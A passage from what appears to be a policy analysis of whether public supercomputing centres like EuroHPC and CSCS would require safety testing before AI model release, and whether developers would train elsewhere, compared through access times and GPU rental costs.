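Public supercomputing centers would probably carry out a testing condition if their funders asked for one, but they have little reason to propose it themselves. This is an inference from what the centers are funded to do and how they have handled other rules. EuroHPC takes no position on such a condition in its 2026 overview of its AI program, and neither does CSCS in its announcements of Apertus.

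### What the centers are funded to deliver

EuroHPC JU's *High-Performance Computing* (2026), a presentation for possible partners, lists four main tasks for EuroHPC. It buys and runs supercomputers, funds research on supercomputing, gives users access, and operates the AI Factories to help a competitive European AI industry grow. None of these tasks concerns the safety of the models that users train. LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories* lists similar goals: to promote the development of large AI models, spread the use of AI across the EU, and build skills.

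Independence from foreign technology is another aim. EuroHPC expects the AI Factories to increase Europe's AI computing capacity fivefold and strengthen its "strategic autonomy". EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026) uses the same phrase and adds technological leadership and competitiveness. The AI Factories are also part of the EU's wider AI Continent Action Plan, which includes "regulatory simplification" as one of its five strands. A new duty for AI developers would conflict with that strand, even if it applied to very few of them.

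The centers tend to describe their success in terms of machines, users and scientific results. EuroHPC JU's *Five Years of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2025) reviews the organization's record by pointing to the supercomputers it has deployed, the access it has given and the research that followed. *Strong growth and new milestones in 2025 set the course ahead* (2026), from Norway's national operator, Sigma2, highlights several hundred projects, a growing number of users and a new machine. A document from the Council of the EU gives EuroHPC the task of opening its machines to many public and private users.

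A center judged by its projects, users and prestige gets no credit for preventing a harmful release, and might be blamed for delaying a popular one. But a testing condition would hardly change the number of projects or users, because very few projects train a large model. The center would have more prestige to lose, since a national language model attracts far more attention than most simulations.

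Prestige could also make a center more cautious. CSCS and LUMI both promote models trained on their machines as trustworthy, and a serious misuse of one would embarrass them. According to CSCS, the Swiss canton of Ticino already uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents, so a scandal could affect public bodies that rely on the model. To protect this trust, a center might welcome outside tests, or it might decide that asking about weapons would only draw attention to the risk.

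### EuroHPC's promise of fast access

EuroHPC promises AI start-ups and smaller companies fast access "with minimal administrative overhead". In November 2025, it said it had made the application process faster and simpler to suit industry, and that some projects could start within days (EuroHPC JU, 2025).

The table compares the main ways to get computing time. Most figures come from EuroHPC's overview and from EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, *Playground Access to AI Factories* and *AI Factories Access Calls*. Stoehr's *AIF User Journey* gives a range of 2 to 10 days for the three industrial modes together. The last column is based on the sample condition's trigger of 10^23 FLOP for a new language model and the earlier assumption of chips like those in Alps running at 30 percent of peak speed.

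| Access mode | Published decision time | Size or length of award | Enough to reach the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground (industry) | At most 2 working days | Small amounts for new users | No |
| Fast Lane (industry) | 4 working days | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours, for at most three months | No, only about half |
| Large Scale (industry) | Within the 2 to 10 days given for industry | More than 50,000 GPU-hours, for up to a year | Yes, from about 94,000 GPU-hours |
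| AI for science | About a month after a cut-off date | Fixed amounts | Depends on the award |
| Regular (conventional supercomputing) | 4 months | 12 months | Depends on the award |
| Extreme Scale (conventional supercomputing) | 6 months | 12 months | Very likely |

Testing would take much longer than most of these decisions. Expert probing alone might take a month, and the sample condition would require the team to send its report at least 30 days before release. If the probing finished before the 30 days began, the two would add about 60 days. That delay is small for a project that spent six months in review but long for a start-up that got its computing time in under two weeks.

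The tests would happen after the award, however, so EuroHPC could keep its promised decision times. It would only need to ask applicants whether they plan to release a model, how large the model will be and who will test it. For a Playground application, EuroHPC checks only eligibility and technical feasibility, and one more yes-or-no question would be unlikely to delay the decision beyond two days. Judging a detailed test plan would take longer, but EuroHPC could do that after the project had started.

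EuroHPC could also leave most small projects alone. Under the assumptions above, a full Fast Lane award would deliver about 5.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is too little to train a new language model past the trigger. A team might combine two awards, which EuroHPC would notice only if it added them up. The other exceptions are biological models and further training of someone else's model, for which about 9,400 GPU-hours would be enough to reach the trigger. A short question on the form would identify both.

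The promise of light administration would be a good reason for EuroHPC to reject a safety review before every award, but not to reject a duty that falls on a few large projects months after the award. Such a duty may be harder to introduce politically than practically, because EuroHPC has spent more than a year telling companies that access is getting simpler.

Supercomputing specialists have also discussed making the machines easier to use. *AI Factories* (2025), a paper on combining supercomputers with cloud services, argues that supercomputers are hard for non-experts to use because users work directly with the hardware. It also mentions a lack of isolation between users. Better isolation would help a center host cyber exercises safely. But if centers also copied the self-service side of cloud computing, their staff would probably know less about each project, and the centers would lose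 some of their advantage over commercial providers.

### CSCS as host and developer

CSCS is the clearest example of how a center's roles can conflict. It describes its mission as providing Swiss researchers with world-class computing and data services. But a testing condition on Alps would require it to check Apertus, a project it helps to lead.

*Apertus*, EPFL's 2025 announcement of the model's first release, reports that CSCS put more than 10 million GPU-hours into the model and into others built for specific fields. At the price range used earlier, two to three dollars per GPU-hour, that would be worth 20 to 30 million dollars. In the announcement, CSCS director Thomas Schulthess calls Apertus "a driver of innovation" and a way to strengthen AI expertise in research, society and industry.

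Schulthess is also a professor at ETH Zurich and one of the 11 advisors Xu and colleagues list for Apertus 1.5. Another advisor, Joost VandeVondele, works at CSCS too. The three project leads come from EPFL and ETH Zurich, so CSCS does not run the project alone. But because CSCS is a unit of ETH Zurich, a review committee inside the center would still belong to one of the model's developers.

CSCS also offers the model to its users through its own service, so a late decision to withhold Apertus 1.5 would have disrupted the center's plans. CSCS probably has little money at stake, because it counts use of the service against computing time that researchers already have. Its conflict of interest comes mostly from concern for its reputation and its staff's attachment to a project they have worked on for years.

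This involvement makes CSCS better informed than an ordinary host, which would have to rely on what the team chose to disclose. Its senior staff could ask the developers about problems at any time. But because CSCS staff worked on the machine and not on the safety tests, they were not well placed to judge the developers' answers about dangerous capabilities.

So CSCS is both better informed and less independent than a center that only provides computing time. There is no sign that it pressured the people who tested Apertus 1.5, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if a center in this position had done so, particularly when the full test report is available only on request.

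A condition could also lead other teams on Alps to suspect CSCS of favoring its own project, Apertus, if CSCS delayed their models or approved Apertus quickly. The outside panel in the sample condition would address this suspicion, provided that CSCS did not choose its members. CSCS could still tell the panel what it knows about the training run, which the panel would otherwise have to request from the developers.

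The Apertus project's voluntary tests might make CSCS more willing than other centers to require testing before release. The project's partners have already worked out how to test a model of this size, so a similar rule would add little work for them. Other groups on Alps would face a bigger change. This difference would give CSCS a reason to support the rule, but also give those groups a reason to ask who wrote it.

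CSCS already decides which models to offer through its service. Its *LLM Inference API Service* describes Apertus and "other vetted models", and explains that the list is kept short to use the hardware efficiently and reduce costs. It is unclear whether the vetting covers dangerous capabilities. CSCS could ask for test results before adding a model, which would be a much smaller step than restricting the model's release. The results would also be useful for the service itself, because CSCS does not record prompts or answers and so could not check them for misuse afterward.

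Other centers have had similar double roles, as with Fugaku-LLM, BLOOM and OpenEuroLLM. EuroHPC awards its share of the computing time itself, so it could partly address the problem by also making the decisions about testing instead of leaving them to the host center. But the European Commission, which sits on EuroHPC's board, also promotes European models, so those decisions would still not be fully independent.

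### Whether any center has taken a position

There is little direct evidence of what centers think about a testing condition. EuroHPC's overview and the Apertus announcements don't mention one, but EuroHPC wrote the overview to attract partners and the Apertus institutions wrote the announcements to present a model, so a center could support testing and still leave it out of both. It is unclear whether GENCI, IDRIS, RIKEN or the operators of LUMI have addressed the question in strategy papers, interviews or responses to consultations.

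A national program may fund AI safety research without being willing to require every team to test its model. The NAIRR pilot made safe and trustworthy AI an early priority, but it is unclear whether the pilot has considered such a requirement. Its NAIRR Secure strand is for research that needs extra protection for sensitive data, but protecting a medical dataset does not show what a model trained on it can do.

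The British government promised its AI safety institute, now the AI Security Institute, priority access to the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol. The institute has experienced testers, so the British program could probably make testing before release a condition of access more easily than most programs could. The institute would need time to test academic models, however, and it is unclear whether anyone has proposed such a condition.

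### What the centers' other rules suggest

Centers already accept many restrictions on their users, including bans on military work, sanctions checks and, on Discoverer, research ethics rules. So they have no general objection to attaching conditions to computing time, even conditions on what users do with their results.

These rules take a center much less work than a testing condition would. Staff can check a name against a sanctions list in minutes, and a user can promise not to do military work by signing a form. Testing a model takes specialists and may delay a release that the center hoped to celebrate. Many of the rules also come from governments or protect the center's own systems. The pause in image downloads for Apertus 1.5, for example, addressed a risk to the center's own users, whereas the people harmed by a dangerous model would probably have no connection to the center.

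The lack of a testing condition seems more likely to mean that nobody with authority over the centers has asked for one than that the centers dislike the idea. Academic models of this size are recent, the law does not require their developers to test them for dangerous capabilities, and most of the theory about compute providers concerns commercial clouds. If a center had refused a detailed proposal, that would be much stronger evidence of unwillingness.

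For EuroHPC machines, the decision would largely belong to the Commission and the 37 participating states on the Governing Board rather than the centers. The Commission has a reason to support testing because it enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and could use better information about models just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. But national governments that have paid for a machine to catch up with American and Chinese companies may care more about speed than about testing.

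The centers would probably object less if someone else paid for the testers and decided about release. They would then only have to add questions to a form, set aside some computing time and record whether a report had arrived, which is close to what they already do. They would have more reason to resist if governments asked them to use their existing budgets to hire weapons experts, because that would leave less money for the computing and user support they are funded to provide.

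## Whether developers would train elsewhere

Most teams that train a large model from scratch on a public machine would probably accept a testing condition, because renting the same computing time would cost them millions of dollars. Teams that need less computing and companies with their own chips could leave more easily. No center appears to have imposed such a condition, so the best available evidence for this prediction is what the alternatives cost and how well they work.

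### The price of leaving

The logged training runs for Apertus 1.5 used roughly 2 million of the 9 million GPU-hours allocated. At an illustrative $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, those runs would cost $4 million to $6 million and the whole allocation $18 million to $27 million.

Market prices in 2026 run from the middle of that range to well above it. The Nvidia H100 is the obvious comparison because its nominal peak speed matches that of the chips in Alps. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October. For mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 from an index of transactions and $3.53 as the median advertised rate. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, charges $5.97 an hour for H100s reserved and paid for in advance, according to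 *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) from the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

| Price per GPU-hour | Basis | 2 million GPU-hours | 9 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | Illustrative low | $4.0 million | $18.0 million |
| $2.35 | One-year contract, March 2026 | $4.7 million | $21.2 million |
| $2.74 | Transactions, October 2026 | $5.5 million | $24.7 million |
| $3.00 | Illustrative high | $6.0 million | $27.0 million |
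| $3.53 | Median advertised rate, October 2026 | $7.1 million | $31.8 million |
| $5.97 | AWS reserved capacity, October 2026 | $11.9 million | $53.7 million |

SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps AI companies find chips to rent, so it has an interest in this market. But its composite index, described in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, is $2.82, close to the transaction figure. The table covers only the chips, and a team that left Alps would also have to pay engineers for the kind of tuning that CSCS staff did for Apertus.

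Testing would cost much less than training elsewhere. Without the human trial, the test program budgeted earlier needs about 20,700 GPU-hours, which would cost $57,000 at $2.74 an hour. Adding 500 hours of specialists' time at an assumed $150 an hour brings the total to about $132,000. Leaving would cost a project like Apertus 1.5 roughly 40 times as much, even if it rented only enough computing time for the logged runs. Under the sample condition, the center would also pay the outside tester, so the main burden on the team would be the delay.

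The gap is much narrower for small projects. A language model just large enough to trigger the sample condition needs about 94,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $258,000, only twice the testing budget. The first version of the DNA model Evo took about 64,500 GPU-hours, which would cost $177,000 at the same hourly rate. A well-funded laboratory could pay that much to avoid a review it thought would be slow or unfair.

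### What academic groups have to spend

Few academics have money for cloud computing. In an April 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, reported in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and very few used the cloud. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey with the same four-GPU figure, in which 85 percent had no cloud budget. Four GPUs would take 57 years to deliver 2 million GPU-hours.

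The 2024 survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, and its questions were about what one person or project could use, so its results reveal little about a consortium that can raise money from several governments. An earlier survey better shows how unequal access is. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) found that 62 percent of respondents had fewer than eight GPUs, while the 15 people with more than 100 each had 86 percent of the GPUs counted. Its respondents included people at large companies, who had the most GPUs.

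Even rich universities rely on public machines. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-active in the US, used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on US national resources from 2014 to 2023. These universities are the most likely to have good clusters of their own, which suggests that campus clusters supplement national machines more than they replace them.

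The surveys count chips, not finished models, so it is unclear what share of notable academic models were trained on public machines rather than on clouds or private clusters.

### Moving to another public center

The cheapest way to avoid one center's condition would be to apply to another, where computing time is also free. Teams already change machines. For example, the EuroLLM team trained its 22-billion-parameter model, released by February 2026, on MareNostrum 5 in Spain and now has a grant on JUPITER in Germany. JUPITER's much greater speed could by itself explain that move.

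A EuroHPC decision on a new application for a research project can take one to six months, so a team that left because of a 30-day wait before release could easily lose more time than it saved. Eligibility rules also limit the choice, since most centers mainly serve researchers from their own country or from the countries that paid for the machine.

The software also has to suit the new machine. Xu and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning software for Apertus 1.5 needed changes to several outside programs before it would run on Alps, whose chips combine a GPU with an ARM processor. Two of the network faults they met at large scale resembled faults from the first Apertus campaign, which helped them find the causes faster. A team that moved would lose some of this knowledge, but some of its work would carry over, as Ai2 showed when it trained OLMo on both AMD and Nvidia chips with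 similar results.

Moving the model itself is easy. A full checkpoint of Apertus 1.5 70B, with everything needed to resume training, takes up about 1.2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection could transfer in about 16 minutes. A team with computing time at two centers could therefore start training at one and finish at the other.

### Commercial cloud and donated time

A nonprofit can train a large model on a commercial cloud, as the Arc Institute did on Nvidia's with Evo 2, its 2025 DNA model with up to 40 billion parameters. Evo 2's estimated training compute would take about 2.1 million GPU-hours at the speed assumed for Alps, or $5.6 million at this October's transaction price. Few academic groups could pay that without help from a company, and the company would have to see some benefit in helping.

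Developers with the money to train elsewhere may still not find enough GPUs to rent. The main runs for the 70B Apertus 1.5 used 2,048 GPUs at once, but SemiAnalysis reported that in early 2026 it was hard to find even 64 H100s or the similar H200s. Half the providers it asked had sold out, and its price history lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February through April. Prices have stayed high since. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that by October, H100 rents had risen 35 percent since January and H200 rents 160 percent, using figures that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz took from Ornn Data.

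The market currently favors a center that wants to impose a condition. That could change if the supply of chips catches up with demand. Teams that accept the condition only because they have nowhere else to go would then need another reason to accept it.

### University and foundation clusters

A university's own machines are free to its researchers, but they are usually too small. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes typical shared campus resources as a few hundred data-center GPUs, with long waits for users. If one team had sole use of 300 campus GPUs as fast as those in Alps, the logged runs for Apertus 1.5 would take about nine months, but training a model just above the sample trigger would take only 13 days.

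Some university projects are larger. LLM360, an open-model project with close ties to MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, released K2 in 2024. LLM360 trained this 65-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens in a conventional cluster, which works out to about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than was used to train BLOOM. It is unclear who owned the cluster. A university with rich backers could train a model this way, but most universities could not.

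Some academics get access to much larger machines through companies. According to the workshop report, joint projects and student internships let researchers use clusters of up to tens of thousands of GPUs at Google, Meta and Nvidia. The company would then have a say in what the team could publish.

### Training over the internet

Volunteers can also pool their computers. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a 2021 training run that volunteers finished in 22 days on consumer hardware. The same run would have taken more than three months on a standard server with eight GPUs. Three months on that server is about 17,500 GPU-hours on chips that are now old, so the model was small.

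Recent runs are much larger. All four in the table come from start-ups, although two of the developers of Covenant-72B work at Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal. The compute estimates use the same rule as before.

| Run | Developer and year | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Open to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | No |
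| Consilience | Nous Research, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | No |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI, March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research, July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Yes |

The main obstacle to training elsewhere is communication, because a supercomputer's processors exchange data at every step of training, over links far faster than a home or office connection. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to exchange data much less often. Each participant trains its own full copy of the model for 30 steps, then sends the others only the largest changes, in a form more than 146 times smaller than the full update. The participants average these changes, update their copies and repeat the process.

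Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 65.5 for K2. It did worse than both on four of the other six tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result is respectable for the method but does not suggest that such networks can produce leading models.

"Open to anyone" also needs some qualification, because each participant in Covenant-72B was expected to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Renting those would cost about $21,000 a month at the SemiAnalysis index price of $3.68 per chip per hour. Fewer people took part than the developers had planned, so they had to extend the training schedule.

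Pluralis-8B was trained mostly on consumer graphics cards. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, split the model into seven stages, so each contributor held only one part and passed compressed results to the next. Over 40 days, 330 contributors' machines took part, and the network processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster would have. Its total speed was about that of 30 Alps processors. At that rate, training the first Apertus 70B would take around 23 years.

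Covenant-72B already took more computing to train than BLOOM, but only about a thirteenth as much as the first Apertus 70B. A network can grow, but a university team would need to attract owners of expensive hardware or pay them. For now, a team that simply wants to avoid a month of testing is unlikely to take this route.

If decentralized training did become practical, testing before release would be harder to arrange. Every participant in a run like Covenant-72B has a full copy of the model throughout training, so other people already have the weights before anyone can test the finished version. Pluralis instead aims to prevent any contributor from ever assembling the whole model, so an outside tester would need the network's cooperation to make a version with refusals removed.

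### Splitting the work

A team could also use the public center for the part that needs the most computing and do the rest elsewhere. Training for Apertus 1.5 was split this way on a small scale, for technical reasons. During reinforcement learning, the GPUs in Alps did the training, while the programs that checked the models' answers ran on a separate cluster of ordinary processors.

The last stages of training are the easiest to move. Covenant AI trained its model to chat in a stage separate from the main run, using 14.8 billion tokens, just over 1 percent of the total. That stage would take about 6,000 GPU-hours on chips like those in Alps, and renting them would cost about $16,000. A team could train a base model on a public machine, turn it into a chat model on rented chips and argue that the finished model came from somewhere else.

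The center can prevent this by applying the condition to any model that the same team builds from weights trained on the machine. It is harder to deal with a team that does most of its training elsewhere and uses the public machine only briefly, because the center has little computing time to withhold and may not know how the rest of the training went.

### Starting from an existing model

Many groups do not need a large allocation because they can start from someone else's published weights. Xu and colleagues present this as a benefit of Apertus, since institutions that cannot train such a model from scratch can continue training it or fine-tune it on their own machines.

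The sample condition would cover further training at a center if it used more than 10^22 FLOP, or about 9,400 GPU-hours. Renting that much GPU time costs about $26,000. Four GPUs as fast as those in Alps could do the training in 98 days. Even a researcher with typical resources might therefore manage it without applying for computing time, though many academic GPUs are slower.

Further training of existing open-weight models is a more serious gap than the decentralized networks. The strongest open-weight models come from companies and are more capable than anything academics have trained from scratch, so a group that adds specialist training to one of them might produce a more dangerous model than Apertus at a tiny fraction of the cost. A supercomputing center can't require testing of work done on a laboratory's own server, but a research funder could by making testing a condition of the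 grant.

### Who would stay and who would go

The eight models listed at the start give a rough idea of how developers would have responded to a condition at a single center. Three would very likely have been trained at the same center anyway, because CSCS helps lead both Apertus projects and Fugaku-LLM was meant largely to show that Fugaku could train a language model. Three others could have moved their main training run with modest effort, because EuroLLM, OpenEuroLLM and OVHcloud all have access to more than one public machine. BLOOM and Poro are harder to predict, since each depended on a large award at one center but had a company on the team that might have found computing elsewhere.

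So a testing requirement at one center might change about as many projects as it could drive elsewhere. Fewer would probably leave, because this count includes teams that would be willing to have their models tested. The Apertus team tested its models voluntarily, and developers who call their models trustworthy would find it awkward to leave a center over a safety check. Some would also value a free test by outside specialists.

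Companies are the most likely to train elsewhere, because free time on public supercomputers saves them money but they don't need it. OVHcloud runs its own cloud, and Domyn, which leads the EUROPA project, has thousands of chips.

Groups that build biological models are a bigger concern because their models are among those that most need testing. These groups often need little computing, and they can attract a commercial partner, as Evo 2's developers did. A testing condition that kept the large translation models but drove away the biologists would look successful in the center's records while missing much of the risk. Teams could also avoid testing without moving, for example by keeping a model just below the threshold that triggers it or by releasing the model only to other researchers.

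### What common terms would change

If the same condition applied to every EuroHPC machine, a team could no longer avoid it by choosing a different EuroHPC call. Of the three projects above that could have moved, EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM would have gained little by switching machines, but OVHcloud would still have had its own hardware.

Common terms would also make the penalty stronger. Losing future allocations would mean little if a team that broke the rules at one center could apply to another a month later. The centers would need to share a record of breaches and set the same length of ban. They could also accept one another's test reports, so that a project with time on four machines would not have to repeat the same tests for each.

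EuroHPC cannot close every gap alone. Computing time that national programs award on the same hardware would still need matching national rules, and Alps in Switzerland and Fugaku in Japan are outside the system. An agreement with Switzerland and Japan would help, but less than one between the European governments, because researchers can't move freely between national programs.

A common rule would also remove one reason for directors to hesitate, which is the worry that users will leave for a center with looser terms.

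### Observed and predicted moves

Every move described here has an explanation other than avoiding tests. The EuroLLM team gained a faster machine, OpenEuroLLM needed more time than one center would give it, and the Arc Institute had Nvidia's cloud available. These cases show that developers can change machines, but not that a testing condition would make them do it.

Before adopting a condition, a center could ask recent applicants what other computing they had been offered and whether a 30-day wait would have changed their plans, although people tend to overstate their objections to a rule they hope to prevent. Once the condition was in force, the center could compare applications for large models before and after, and check where former users trained their next models. A clear pattern would probably take several years to emerge, because there are only a handful of such projects each year,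 and new machines and changing rental prices also affect where developers train.
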